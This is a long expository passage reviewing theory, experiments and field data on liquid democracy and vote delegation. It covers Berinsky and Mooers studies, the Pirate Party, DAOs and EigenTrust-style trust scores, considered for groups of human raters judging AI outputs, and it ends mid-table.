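A theorem about the worst network doesn't measure how often bad networks occur. *Tracking Truth with Liquid Democracy* (Berinsky, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) studies typical cases, using a model in which voters choose delegates at random from the whole group. Each voter's accuracy is drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Delegations can form cycles, and the model counts every vote that ends up in one as wrong.

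They proved that any harm from delegation vanishes in large groups if two conditions almost always hold. The largest weight must become a negligible share of the total, so that individual errors still average out. Delegation must also raise the average accuracy behind the votes by at least a fixed amount. Three models of how people delegate meet both conditions:

- **Upward delegation.** Everyone has the same probability of delegating, and those who delegate pick a more accurate voter at random. To see why the largest weight stays limited, imagine adding voters one at a time, from the most accurate to the least. Each newcomer either votes, which starts a new group of votes, or joins an existing group with a probability proportional to its size. Big groups attract more newcomers, but new groups keep forming, so no group keeps a fixed share of the total.
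- **Confidence-based delegation.** Less accurate voters are more likely to delegate, but they pick a delegate completely at random. Because some people always vote, each person receives less than one direct delegation on average, and the chains leading to any one person soon die out. The largest weight grows no faster than log n. Average accuracy rises because the people who keep their votes tend to be better judges.
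- **General continuous delegation.** Everyone has the same probability of delegating and might choose anyone, but better judges are more likely choices. The largest weight again grows no faster than log n. This depends on a limit to how much more attractive the best judge can be than the worst, which rules out a celebrity who attracts a large share of all delegations.

In the upward model, the most accurate voter's share of the votes becomes negligible as the group grows, but it can still be large in practice. A formula from the proof gives that voter's average weight. With 10,000 voters who each delegate with probability 50%, the average is about 113 votes. If they delegate with probability 90%, it is about 4,100 votes, or 41% of the total, and the group would need about 15 billion members before the share fell to 10%.

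Delegation also adds little in large groups whose voters are right more than half the time on average, because a majority vote is already almost certain to be right. Berinsky and colleagues find large gains when average accuracy is below half and delegation lifts it above half. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, object that this is a strange case if voters know their own accuracy. Someone who knows they are right only 40% of the time on yes-or-no questions could vote against their own judgment and be right 60% of the time.

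### Small groups with known experts

Results about very large groups are of little use for a panel of three or five raters. Mooers and colleagues instead studied groups of any fixed size in which everyone is right at least half the time. In their model, everyone knows who the experts are and how accurate they are. The other voters know their own accuracy, which lies between 50% and the experts' level, but not one another's. A delegated vote goes to a randomly chosen expert, and everyone wants the group to be right.

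They looked for equilibria, in which no voter could improve the group's chances by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibria they considered, all the experts vote, and the other voters delegate if their accuracy is below a threshold. They proved that any finite group with at least one expert and two non-experts has an equilibrium with some delegation that is strictly more accurate than a majority vote.

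The proof starts with everyone voting. A voter whose accuracy is barely above 50% could then improve the group's chances by delegating, so universal voting isn't an equilibrium, and the best combination of strategies must be more accurate. When everyone has the same goal, that best combination must also be an equilibrium, because otherwise someone could improve on it.

Mooers and colleagues calculated the gain for two groups. The experts are right 70% of the time, and the other voters' accuracy is spread evenly between 50% and 70%.

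| | Five voters, one expert | Fifteen voters, three experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of majority vote | 71.7% | 83.2% |
| Accuracy of best equilibrium with delegation | 73.1% | 84.3% |
| Expected share of non-experts who delegate | 21.5% | 16.2% |
| Non-experts delegate if their accuracy is below | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| Accuracy of best equilibrium with abstention | 72.4% | 84.9% |
| Expected share of non-experts who abstain | 40% | 40% |

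The majority vote of five is as accurate as in the earlier example because the non-experts again average 60%. Uncoordinated delegation raises accuracy by 1.4 percentage points here, compared with less than 0.03 in the earlier example. The people who delegate know that their own judgment is little better than a coin toss, so the group loses almost nothing without their votes. Someone who is right 55% of the time should still vote, even though the expert is right 70% of the time.

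The group of five has another equilibrium, in which everyone delegates to the expert and accuracy drops to 70%. Nobody can fix this alone by taking back their vote, because the expert would still hold four of the five. The theorem shows that a good equilibrium exists but doesn't guarantee that people will reach it, and in Mooers and colleagues' own experiments people delegated far too often.

Abstention is a simpler way to reduce the influence of people who know little. In the group of fifteen, it works better than delegation because it gives more weight to everyone who still votes, not just the experts. But it has no similar guarantee, because in some groups a majority vote is more accurate than any equilibrium in which people abstain.

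In most of the paper's numerical examples, delegation or abstention raises the chance of a correct decision by only 1–3%. The gain is larger when the experts are much more accurate than the others. It is 14% for a group of five in which one expert is right 90% of the time and the other four are right between 50% and 70% of the time.

Delegation may still be worthwhile when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it saves effort. *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner, 2018) models voters who weigh their accuracy against the effort of voting themselves. Suppose a rater could be right 75% of the time but would give up as much as 10 percentage points of accuracy to avoid the work. They would rather delegate to someone who is right 70% of the time. The vote becomes less accurate, but the rater has time for other items.

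### How the results fit together

These theorems are compatible because they concern different groups and different kinds of guarantee. Kahng and colleagues showed that for every useful local rule, they could design a network in which it fails. Berinsky and colleagues let everyone choose a delegate from the whole group, which makes a star extremely unlikely when the group is large. In Mooers and colleagues' model, voters can adjust their threshold to the size of the group, the number of experts and the spread of accuracy, none of which a local rule can use.

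Much therefore depends on how raters find their delegates. If a developer shows everyone the same short list of top performers, the delegation graph may come to look like a star. If raters choose among many coworkers they know from their own work, it may look more like one of Berinsky and colleagues' random graphs.

All these results concern questions with two possible answers, one of which is correct. They also assume that voters all want to find it, so nobody uses delegated votes to push an answer they believe is wrong. Neither assumption fits a dispute over values.

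The theorems also assume that the people who cast votes make independent errors. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) relaxes this assumption and defines a stricter form of positive gain, which must hold for every value of a signal that affects the votes. Correlated errors can also favor delegation. If the four 60%-accurate raters in the first example always made the same mistakes, a majority vote would be right only 60% of the time, and they should all delegate to the expert.

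## What people did when experiments let them delegate

The theorems don't establish how often people delegate or how well they choose their delegates, which only observation can show. Two of the teams that proved the theorems also ran experiments. Berinsky and colleagues let people who knew one another pick their own delegates, and the results were encouraging. Mooers and colleagues told people who the experts were, and people delegated so often that they would probably have done better with a plain majority vote.

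### A quiz among acquaintances

In 2022 Berinsky and colleagues ran their experiment with 168 people in six groups of 14 to 50. The groups came from company workshops, an undergraduate class, a research department and academic conferences, so most participants knew the others at least slightly. They took quizzes of eight true-or-false questions each, on subjects such as famous landmarks, film music, English idioms and upcoming tennis matches. Before seeing the questions, participants read a brief description of the subject and decided whether to answer for themselves or delegate all eight answers to someone they named. Five groups took four quizzes and the sixth took twelve.

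At the end, participants also answered the questions they had delegated, so the researchers could calculate each quiz's result both with delegation and by majority vote, using the same people and answers.

Participants delegated in 505 of 1,096 cases, or 46%. The rate ranged from 22% for a quiz on national flags to 80% for one on the results of basketball games. Less accurate participants delegated more often, with ten extra percentage points of accuracy lowering the odds of delegating by about a fifth. But the tendency was weak, as the correlation between accuracy and delegating was −0.17.

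The choice of delegate was also better than random, though not by much. The researchers sorted participants into four bands by their estimated accuracy on each quiz:

| Average accuracy in the band | Share of participants | Share of delegations received |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 16% | 16% |
| 60% | 32% | 21% |
| 75% | 35% | 32% |
| 88% | 17% | 31% |

The best band received nearly twice its share of delegations and the worst band received exactly its share, so people were better at spotting a very good judge than at avoiding a very bad one. These figures imply that the average delegate was right about 71% of the time, compared with about 67% for the average participant.

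Votes rarely concentrated on one person. Of those who voted directly, 15% received one delegation, 6% received two and about 5% received five or more. The exception was a quiz on the Wimbledon tennis tournament, where one person in a group of 36 ended up with more than half the votes. Only four delegation cycles occurred, each between two people. The researchers resolved these by counting both people's own answers, and they also counted the answers of anyone whose delegate hadn't completed the quizzes. Counting these answers makes delegation look better than leaving them out would.

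The published paper compares group accuracy only in an online appendix, but a member of the team also reported the comparison in a doctoral thesis, *Diversity and Expertise in Representative Governance* (Revel, 2023). Delegation clearly raised the average accuracy behind the votes, by 3 percentage points. The groups' decisions were also right about 3 points more often with delegation, but this difference had a standard error of 2.5 points (p = 0.23), so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 8.

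Berinsky and colleagues conclude that delegation is more likely than direct voting to find the truth under conditions like these. Their main evidence is how people delegated, which resembled the behaviour their theorems require in large groups. The measured accuracy of the six groups adds little support. Revel is more cautious, concluding that any advantage is small and varies greatly from one subject to another.

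Absent delegates may be a bigger practical problem than cycles. In a separate survey, Revel asked members of a research institute at MIT eleven open questions about how to run the institute, such as whether to launch an academic journal. Of 263 members, 117 took part. Their delegations formed only three cycles, but about 19% of the people they chose as delegates never took part.

### A game with known odds

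Mooers and colleagues designed their first experiment to match their theory closely. A computer hid a prize in a green or a purple box and gave each of 300 players, mostly students, a hint about the colour. It also told them how likely their hint was to be right. Players were in groups of five with one expert or fifteen with three, the two cases for which the researchers had calculated the gains from delegation. Each expert's hint had a 70% chance of being right. The other players could vote or delegate to a randomly chosen expert. In a parallel version, they could vote or abstain. Each session lasted 40 rounds, and the computer reshuffled the roles every round.

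Non-experts delegated two to three and a half times as often as in the best equilibrium. In that equilibrium, they delegate about 22% of the time in the small group and 16% in the large one. If each of the four non-experts in a small group delegates half the time, at least two delegate in 69% of rounds, which is enough for the expert to decide the outcome alone.

Players still delegated far too often in the last ten rounds, even though they learned after each round where the prize was and, in most cases, how many people had delegated. Groups of five have another equilibrium, in which everyone delegates, but the players hadn't settled into that one either. Only 7 of the 90 people who played that version always delegated. When others delegate too much, the best response is to delegate less.

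Mooers and colleagues suspect that players compared themselves only with the expert and overlooked the rest of the group. A player whose hint is 65% reliable would be right to defer to an expert whose hint is 70% reliable if there were no one else in the group. In a larger group, losing that player's judgment may matter more than the expert's small advantage. The behaviour of well-informed players fits this explanation. Non-experts whose hints were at least 65% reliable delegated in 37% of decisions in the small group and 27% in the large group. When the option was abstention rather than delegation, such players abstained in only 9% and 13% of decisions, respectively.

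The evidence fit two other explanations less well. If people delegated because they saw abstention as cowardly and delegation as responsible, they should have abstained too rarely, but they didn't. If they delegated because they feared that too many poorly informed people were voting, they should have reacted to news of how many others had delegated in the previous round, but there was little sign that they did.

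Over-delegation had a small effect on results. Across two group sizes and two versions of the procedure, delegation did slightly worse than majority vote in three of four comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The two rules gave the same answer more than 70% of the time, which left few decisions on which to compare them.

The researchers also simulated 100,000 re-runs of the experiment by resampling their players into new groups. On decisions where the two rules disagreed, majority vote was right more often than delegation in 70% of the re-runs for groups of five and 67% for groups of fifteen. The paper's introduction presents this as majority vote being right more than two-thirds of the time when the rules disagree, but the detailed results show a much narrower gap. In groups of five, the most likely result was that majority vote was right on about 54% of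 the disputed decisions and delegation on about 46%. Since the rules disagreed on roughly a quarter of all decisions, the overall difference is about 2 percentage points.

Resampling also adds no evidence beyond what the original players provided. Delegation matched or beat majority vote in about three re-runs out of ten, so the advantage of majority vote is far from conclusive. For groups of five, majority vote beat delegation in 85% of the re-runs based on the first version of the procedure but only 55% of those based on the second. The evidence that people delegate too much is therefore much stronger than the evidence that doing so led to fewer correct answers.

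### Abstaining instead of delegating

People who doubt their own judgment can also abstain, which strengthens all the remaining votes equally. Abstaining requires less knowledge than delegating, because people only have to decide whether their own judgment is worth adding and don't have to find a better judge.

Players in the game abstained at close to the recommended rate of 40%. Abstention matched or slightly beat majority vote in every comparison, though again the differences were not statistically significant. In the resampled groups of fifteen, abstention was most likely right on about 57% of the decisions where the two methods disagreed.

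Abstention is also more forgiving of mistakes than delegation. Mooers and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the non-experts used the wrong cut-off for deciding whether their hint was good enough to vote on. In groups of fifteen, the range of cut-offs that beat majority vote was half as wide for delegation as for abstention. The worst possible loss from delegation was more than six times the best possible gain.

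Abstention makes a group less accurate when the people who abstain out of modesty are nearly as good as the experts. Suppose three experts are right 70% of the time and twelve other people are right 65% of the time on average. If the twelve abstain, the group is right 78% of the time. If everyone votes, it is right about 90% of the time.

For a developer, the equivalent is a button that lets raters skip an item. But voting in the game was free, while judging a long AI answer takes effort, so raters who can skip may avoid tedious items as well as those they can't judge.

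### Moving dots

People outside a laboratory rarely know exactly how accurate they are, and seeing "55%" next to "70%" may have prompted players to delegate. Mooers and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment without such numbers. They recruited 550 people online and showed them 300 moving dots for one second at a time. A few dots, 3% or 5% depending on the group, drifted together to the left or right while the rest moved at random. After reporting the direction, half of the participants chose between voting and delegating, and the other half chose between voting and abstaining.

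The groups had 5, 15 or 125 members. The experts were the 20% of each group with the best scores on the previous 40 displays. Participants earned money for their own correct answers and for the group's, but received no feedback after each display.

People again delegated more often than others abstained, more than twice as often in groups of five and 60% more often in groups of fifteen. Participants' accuracies were not known, so there is no theoretical rate to compare this with. But those who delegated were almost as accurate as those who voted, so delegation did little to filter out poor judgments.

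What did predict delegation was how people thought they compared with the experts. They judged their own accuracy well and greatly overrated the experts:

| | Easier displays | Harder displays |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy, as believed | 58% | 55% |
| Own accuracy, actual | 59% | 56% |
| Experts' accuracy, as believed | 71% | 70% |
| Experts' accuracy, actual | 63% | 59% |

People thought the experts were 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate than themselves, but the experts were only about 4 or 5 points more accurate than the other participants. Given the actual accuracies on the easier displays, the log-odds rule would give a single expert in a group of five about 1.6 times as many votes as anyone else. If two people delegate to the expert, the expert holds three of the five votes, decides alone and is right 63% of the time. A majority vote of all five would be right about 67% of the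 time.

Majority vote gave the most correct decisions at every group size. When the researchers resampled these data, majority vote beat delegation on the disputed decisions in 87% of re-runs for groups of five, 97% for groups of fifteen and 95% for the group of 125. This is stronger evidence than the laboratory game provided, although the figure for 125 comes from a single group. Abstention was close to majority vote at every size, with majority vote ahead in 58%, 69% and 48% of re-runs, respectively.

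### Why the two teams disagree

| | Quiz among acquaintances | Game with known odds | Moving dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size | 14 to 50 | 5 or 15 | 5, 15 or 125 |
| Possible delegates | Anyone in the group | Labelled experts | Labelled experts |
| What people knew about them | Personal impressions | Exact accuracy | That they had scored in the top fifth |
| Payment for correct decisions | No | Yes | Yes |
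| Group accuracy with delegation, compared with majority vote | About 3 points higher, not significant | Slightly lower in most comparisons, not significant | Lower at every group size |

The most obvious difference is how people found their delegates. Revel points out that an experiment with strangers can't show whether people know which of their peers are knowledgeable, which is what delegation is meant to make use of. Acquaintances also know different things about one another, so their delegations tend to spread out, whereas every delegated vote goes to the same fifth of the group when an experimenter labels that fifth as experts. But the labels were accurate, so the group avoided the mistakes people make when they choose delegates without them. Delegation should therefore have worked better with Mooers and colleagues' experts than with delegates whom people had to find themselves.

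Spreading delegated votes among many experts doesn't guarantee that delegation will beat majority vote. In the group of 125, 25 experts shared the delegated votes at random, so nobody could dominate, but delegation still did worse. This is probably because the experts were barely better than the people whose judgments they replaced. Accuracy varied much more in the quizzes, where the best band was right twice as often as the worst. A film enthusiast can be far better than a colleague at recognising theme music, but few people are far better than others at watching dots. This explanation remains a conjecture because neither team varied the gap in skill while holding everything else constant.

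The teams also applied different tests. Berinsky and colleagues asked mainly whether people behave in ways that would make large groups accurate, while Mooers and colleagues asked whether small groups made the best use of the votes they had. Only the laboratory game had a benchmark for judging whether people delegated too much, so the 46% delegation rate in the quizzes may have been too high, about right or too low.

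None of the experiments was large enough to measure a small difference precisely. Berinsky and colleagues had 256 group decisions, and Mooers and colleagues had 480 for groups of five in the laboratory game. If two rules disagree on a quarter of decisions and one is right 2 percentage points more often overall, a study needs about 5,000 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chance could easily produce a gain of 3 points in one setting and a loss of 2 in another, even if delegation made no difference in either.

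### When raters can see one another's credentials

A developer who lets raters delegate has to decide what raters can see about one another. Job titles, past scores and badges would help raters find good delegates, but would also make the setup more like the experiments with labelled experts.

People can overestimate experts who were chosen by their scores. Someone who is right 59% of the time will score within about 8 percentage points of that on most sets of 40 questions, so the top scorers in any set owe part of their lead to luck. The participants who watched the dots estimated the experts' accuracy at close to what the top fifth scored on the current set of displays. That was too high, because the experts had earned their label on earlier displays and their luck didn't carry over. A leaderboard of raters would encourage the same mistake unless the developer adjusted the scores for chance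 or based them on long records.

In the laboratory game, players knew exactly how accurate the experts were and still delegated far too often. They overlooked the value of their own votes to the group, which an expert's credentials don't show, so better information about experts wouldn't solve the whole problem. A developer could limit how many votes one rater may receive, or let raters skip items instead of delegating them.

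Credentials should be more useful when they mark a large difference in skill. A pharmacist may be so much better than other raters at checking a dose that the others' votes add little, in which case even heavy delegation to the pharmacist does no harm. Heavy delegation is riskier on tasks such as judging which of two essays is clearer, where a professional editor may be only slightly better than the other raters but seem far better to them.

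## Concentration of influence in working delegation systems

None of these experiments lasted long enough for influence to build up over months or years. Longer records exist from a political party, a company and a group of blockchain organisations, where people delegated votes on real decisions. Those decisions had no known correct answers, so researchers can trace who gained influence but can't tell whether the decisions became more accurate.

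### The German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party used LiquidFeedback to find out what its members thought of policy proposals. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed daily copies of the party's database from August 2010 to November 2013. The platform had 13,836 registered users, who made 14,964 delegations and cast about 499,000 votes on 6,517 proposals.

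Most voters held no delegations, and only 38 people ever had more than 100. Members called the most powerful of them super-voters. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) cites *Der Spiegel* as writing that one man's vote "was like a decree" although he held no party office.

Kling and colleagues found that the inequality grew over time, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same number of delegations and close to 1 when one person receives nearly all of them. The share of mutual delegations fell over the same period. The network had looked like groups of friends, but it was turning into one of ordinary members linked to super-voters. After a party congress in 2011, members argued about whether this arrangement was still democratic, and many users became inactive.

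The effect on results was smaller than the argument might suggest. When Kling and colleagues removed all delegated votes from the count, 84.9% of results stayed the same. This count treats everyone who delegated as abstaining, so it doesn't show what would have happened if they had voted directly.

The researchers also compared how often voters could have decided a result with how often they did. A voter's chance of being able to decide the result grew roughly in proportion to their weight. But on average, powerful voters reversed the result in only about one in three of the votes they could have decided. In the rest, they voted for the outcome that would have won anyway.

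Kling and colleagues conclude that super-voters used their power wisely, perhaps because every vote was public and members could withdraw a delegation immediately. Agreeing with the majority shows restraint, but it isn't evidence of good judgment. If delegation is meant to improve accuracy, experts have to overrule the majority when it is wrong. Kling and colleagues also warn that super-voters who hold back now may not always do so.

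### Measuring concentration

The effective number of delegates is a useful measure of concentration. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, where each voter's share is their weight divided by the total weight. When the weight is split equally among several people, the effective number is the number of those people, and when one person holds almost all of it, the effective number is close to 1.

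Suppose ten raters delegate until three people hold weights of 5, 4 and 1. The squared shares are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01, which sum to 0.42, so the effective number is 1 / 0.42, or about 2.4. The table compares this case with two others and also gives the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of people who together hold more than half the votes.

| Weights | Largest share | Effective number | Nakamoto coefficient |
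|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people with 1 each | 10% | 10 | 6 |
| 5, 4 and 1 | 50% | 2.4 | 2 |
| 6, 2, 1 and 1 | 60% | 2.4 | 1 |

The last two cases have the same effective number, but in the last one a single person decides every majority vote. With weights of 5, 4 and 1, nobody can win alone. Kling and colleagues use these weights to point out that the person with one vote has as much influence as the person with four, because either can give the person with five a majority. The effective number describes how widely votes are spread, so a developer who wants to know whether one rater can decide results should also check the largest share.

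### Google and blockchain organisations

Google's employees could delegate votes on an internal system from March 2012 to February 2015. *Google Votes* (Hardt and Lopes, 2015) reports that about 15,000 people cast over 87,000 votes, mostly about food. Only 3.6% of the votes were delegated, and about nine in ten of those seem to have come from a single snack fair, where delegates cast 4.7% of some 62,000 votes. One vegan employee advertised his expertise and received 14 delegations. The paper gives no measure of concentration, and only 355 delegations were in force at the end, so there was little delegated influence to concentrate. The trial is better evidence that people are slow to start delegating when they have no particular reason to.

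The stakes are higher in decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online organisations whose members usually get one vote for each digital token they own. In *What happens when anyone can be your representative?*, Hall summarises a study with Sho Miyazaki of 18 DAOs between 2021 and 2023, covering more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. Token holders delegated only about 17% of the voting power. People who already voted often were more likely to delegate, so delegation brought in fewer passive members than its supporters had hoped.

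Delegations clustered on a few popular people. Even they tended to hold only a small fraction of all tokens, but they cast a much larger share of the votes because most tokens went unused. A delegate with 5% of all tokens casts a quarter of the votes if only a fifth of the tokens are used to vote. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) cites a survey of 21 DAOs, 17 of which had a Nakamoto coefficient below 10 for either delegates or token holders. Some of this concentration comes from wealth, since people can also gain votes by buying tokens.

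Delegates in the 18 DAOs took part in only 33% of votes on average. Pirate Party members who had received delegations were more diligent, voting a median of 64 times, compared with 8 for voters overall. A developer therefore can't assume that raters who attract delegations will do the rating, especially if holding delegations requires nothing of them.

### How popularity and chains build on each other

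Power can concentrate even when nobody seeks it. Gölz and colleagues model people who join a platform one at a time and either vote or delegate to someone who joined earlier. As in Berinsky and colleagues' model of upward delegation, large groups of votes tend to grow fastest even if newcomers choose at random. The first person to join can therefore gain a lot of voting weight without being more popular or better informed than anyone else.

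Herding adds to this effect. In the model, the chance of picking someone is proportional to (1 + the number of direct delegations they have received)ʰ, where h is the strength of herding. If h is 0, popularity makes no difference. If h is 1, a person with nine delegations is ten times as likely to attract the next one as a person with none, and if h is 2, a hundred times as likely. In simulations with h = 2, one voter collected nearly all the delegated votes.

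Platforms often make popularity visible. At Google, delegates' advertisements let people see who had already delegated to them. In DAOs, delegates with early support or high visibility tend to attract more votes whether or not they share the wider community's views, according to *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025). Kling and colleagues cite an experiment on an online forum in which comments that already had a positive rating were more likely to receive another.

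Li and Pournaras (2026), in *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, simulated the effect of hiding people's delegations from one another until the count. In 15 runs with 150 voters who could pass votes along chains, one voter ended up with nearly all the voting power when delegations were visible. When they were hidden, the largest share was about 24% and the effective number of delegates was about 10.

This contrast depends on h, which measures how strongly people follow the crowd, and nobody has measured h for delegation. Li and Pournaras treat 0 to 1.5 as plausible because a study of 47 online social networks found roughly that range. About 70% of those networks had values below 1, whereas one person typically becomes almost totally dominant only at values well above 1. The Pirate Party's delegations were visible for more than three years and produced dozens of super-voters rather than one. The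 simulation is therefore better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

Concentration also increased in a second model, which had no chains. Li and Pournaras based it on 222 residents of the Swiss town of Aarau who had voted on local projects and answered a survey. The most popular delegate received 14% of first-choice delegations when choices were hidden, and 64% when they were visible with h set to 1.5.

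### When inequality reflects trust

Unequal influence can be fair. If everyone has the same right to delegate and many people trust the same person, an accurate count will give that person a large weight. Hardt and Lopes argue that liquid democracy tends towards meritocracy, because people gain delegations as they become more expert and lose them when they perform badly. Equal weights aren't ideal for accuracy either, since the log-odds rule gives better judges more votes.

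Hall found that more active delegates received more tokens, which is some evidence that people choose delegates with care. The Pirate Party's record is harder to interpret. Before delegating, members had voted the same way as their future delegate 61% of the time, compared with 51% for two members picked at random, so shared views explain only a little of the pattern. Members may have chosen delegates for their knowledge or simply because they were well known.

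The defence is weakest when people copy one another. If later voters follow earlier ones, a large weight partly reflects who happened to be popular first. Li and Pournaras tested this by rerunning their Aarau model with voters arriving in 40 different random orders. When h was 3, well above the plausible range, the winning projects varied about three times as much from run to run as when choices were hidden.

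Long chains also weaken the link between weight and trust, and even weights that reflect trust faithfully can make a group less accurate.

### Caps, second names and hidden choices

The most direct remedy is to cap the number of votes one person can hold. Kahng and colleagues proved that a cap can make delegation safe in large groups, but Gölz and colleagues object that people can get around it by asking a popular delegate how they are voting and copying the answer. The delegate would then have as much influence as before, but it would be harder to see. This objection is weaker for raters of AI outputs if the developer keeps each rater's judgments private until everyone has answered.

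Grossi and Nitsche warned that limiting delegation chains could backfire by encouraging people to delegate directly to super-voters, which was already becoming more common in the Pirate Party's network.

Gölz and colleagues prefer to let people name two delegates they trust. A program follows both chains and sends the vote to whichever final voter has less weight so far. If people choose the names at random, the largest weight grows only as fast as log₂(ln n) plus a constant, where n is the number of people. When n increases from 10,000 to a million, log₂(ln n) rises from 3.2 to 3.8. If half of the people delegate and each names only one person, the first person's average weight grows tenfold over the same increase.

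The improvement comes from comparing the two weights, since choosing between the two names at random is no better than having one name. A third name adds little. In simulations, the benefit remained large when h was 1 but disappeared when h was 2, because 99% of those who delegated then named the same person twice. The method also does not account for accuracy. If one of a rater's two choices is a much better judge, evening out the weights may give the vote to the worse one.

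Hiding delegations during the vote counters herding by keeping voters from seeing whom others have chosen. In Li and Pournaras's system, voters encrypt their choices. Committee members each hold pieces of the keys and release them after voting closes, so anyone can then check the count. Secrecy during the vote also makes it harder for a vote buyer to confirm that a bribe has worked.

Hiding delegation choices works best for a single vote, because once the count is public, everyone knows who was popular and can follow them next time. Delegates can still campaign, although they can't prove how much support they have. Kling and colleagues suspect that super-voters felt social pressure because everyone could see how much their votes counted. Secrecy may weaken this useful restraint, since delegates wouldn't know their own weight.

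A milder step is to change what people see when they choose a delegate. Hall recommends that websites not sort delegates by the number of votes they already hold. A developer could similarly list raters in random order and leave out their delegation counts.

### Fallback ballots

Other remedies limit the damage when a powerful delegate doesn't vote. Li and Pournaras let people rank up to three delegates and add their own fallback ballot, which counts only if all of those delegates fail. They tested this on data from 20 city elections in which residents had voted on local projects. They assumed that the less engaged half of the voters would delegate to the most engaged tenth, then removed the 30% of delegates with the most delegations. This lost 26.4% of all votes when people had a single delegate each, but only 3.0% when they had fallback ballots.

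The second figure follows from the set-up. Delegates made up a tenth of the voters, so removing 30% of them removed 3% of the electorate. If everyone who delegated has a fallback ballot, the only votes lost are those of the missing delegates themselves. Concentration then makes no difference to the loss, as a further test on five of the elections confirmed:

| What voters provide | Votes lost, hidden choices | Votes lost, visible choices with h = 1.5 |
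|---|---|---|
| One delegate | 26% | 49% |
| Ranked delegates | 17% | 43% |
| Ranked delegates and a fallback ballot | 3% | 3% |

Ranked backups help much less when herding is strong, because people's second and third choices are also popular delegates and disappear in the same attack.

In the Aarau model, fallback ballots also brought the results closer to what they would have been if everyone had voted. Li and Pournaras used people's own ballots as the benchmark, so a method that restores those ballots will tend to score well. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that the results better match a ground truth.

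A rater who prepares a fallback judgment for every item does the work that delegation was supposed to save. If only some raters prepare them, the protection shrinks in proportion. In the 20 elections, the loss rose steadily to 17.1% as the share of delegating voters with a fallback ballot fell from all to none. A developer could instead ask for a fallback judgment only after a delegate has missed the deadline, which would save most of the effort but delay the result.

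## Trust scores computed from who endorses whom

With trust scores, raters still judge the items themselves instead of giving up their judgment to a delegate. The developer can weight each rater's judgments by a score computed from the endorsements the rater receives from colleagues.

The definition behind these scores is circular, since a rater deserves trust if raters who deserve trust endorse them.

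### Solving the circular definition

Trust scores are computed by giving everyone the same score at first and recalculating until the scores settle. Suppose Ada endorses Ben, Ben divides his endorsement equally between Ada and Cleo, and Cleo endorses Ada. In each round, each person passes their whole score to the people they endorse, and their new score is the total they receive.

| Round | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
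|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.417 | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.208 |
| Final | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

Another round leaves the final scores unchanged. Ada receives 0.2 from Ben and 0.2 from Cleo, Ben receives 0.4 from Ada, and Cleo receives 0.2 from Ben. Only Ada endorses Ben, but he scores as highly as she does because she gives him her whole endorsement.

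The endorsements form a matrix C, where cᵢⱼ is the share of rater i's endorsement that goes to rater j. Each round multiplies the list of scores, t, by this matrix. The final scores satisfy t = tC, so they are an eigenvector of C, hence the "Eigen" in names such as EigenTrust. Each rater's score is also the share of time that someone moving from rater to rater by following endorsements at random would spend with them.

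Unequal trust scores don't always change the result of a vote. If three raters have weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, any two of them outvote the third, so the weighted vote always agrees with a simple majority.

### Restarts and trusted seeds

The simple method has two faults. If two raters endorse only each other and start with different scores, they swap scores in every round, so the scores never settle. A group whose members endorse only one another can also absorb trust from outside without returning it. Suppose Dan and Eve join the three raters and endorse only each other, while Cleo now divides her endorsement between Ada and Dan. Some trust passes from Cleo to Dan in every round and none comes back, so Dan and Eve eventually hold all of it.

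PageRank deals with both faults through damping. In each round, a fixed fraction a of everyone's score goes into a common pool, and the pool pays it out again in fixed proportions. If rater j's share of the pool is pⱼ, the final scores satisfy

tⱼ = (1 − a)(t₁c₁ⱼ + t₂c₂ⱼ + … + tₙcₙⱼ) + a·pⱼ.

At each step, the imaginary wanderer has probability a of no longer following endorsements and restarting somewhere else. The fraction 1 − a is the damping factor. In the basic version of PageRank, the restart is equally likely to lead to any of the n raters, so each pⱼ is 1/n. With a at 15%, Dan and Eve's combined share falls from 100% to 65%, which is still far more than the 40% that two of five raters would have in an equal count.

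In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) changed the restarts so that the pool goes only to a few members whom the designers already trust, known as seeds. They wanted to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks, where anyone could join anonymously. If Ada is the only seed in the example, Dan and Eve's share drops to 32%. The method relies heavily on the choice of seeds, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that none should belong to a malicious group. They suggest choosing very few, such as the network's designers.

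EigenTrust also calculates endorsements from past experience instead of relying on stated ones. Each computer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other computer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. It sets negative results to zero, then divides each result by the sum of them all, so that its endorsements add up to 1. A developer could do the same with raters who check one another's work. Suppose Ada approves ten of Ben's judgments and rejects two, approves three of Dan's and rejects one, and approves one of Eve's and rejects four. The differences are 8, 2 and −3, so 80% of her endorsement goes to Ben, 20% to Dan and none to Eve.

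Dividing by the total stops anyone from gaining influence by giving enormous ratings, but it also discards information. Kamvar and colleagues note that a zero can mean either a bad record or no contact. Ada's endorsements show only how Ben and Dan compare with each other, so they would look the same if both were mediocre.

EigenTrust handles a rater who endorses nobody by treating them as endorsing the seeds. The calculation is also quick. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, the scores stopped changing noticeably in fewer than ten rounds.

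### Scores from one person's point of view

Restarts can also return to a single user, which gives that user personal scores. The table shows the original three raters with *a* set to 15%.

| Where restarts lead | Ada's score | Ben's score | Cleo's score |
|---|---|---|---|
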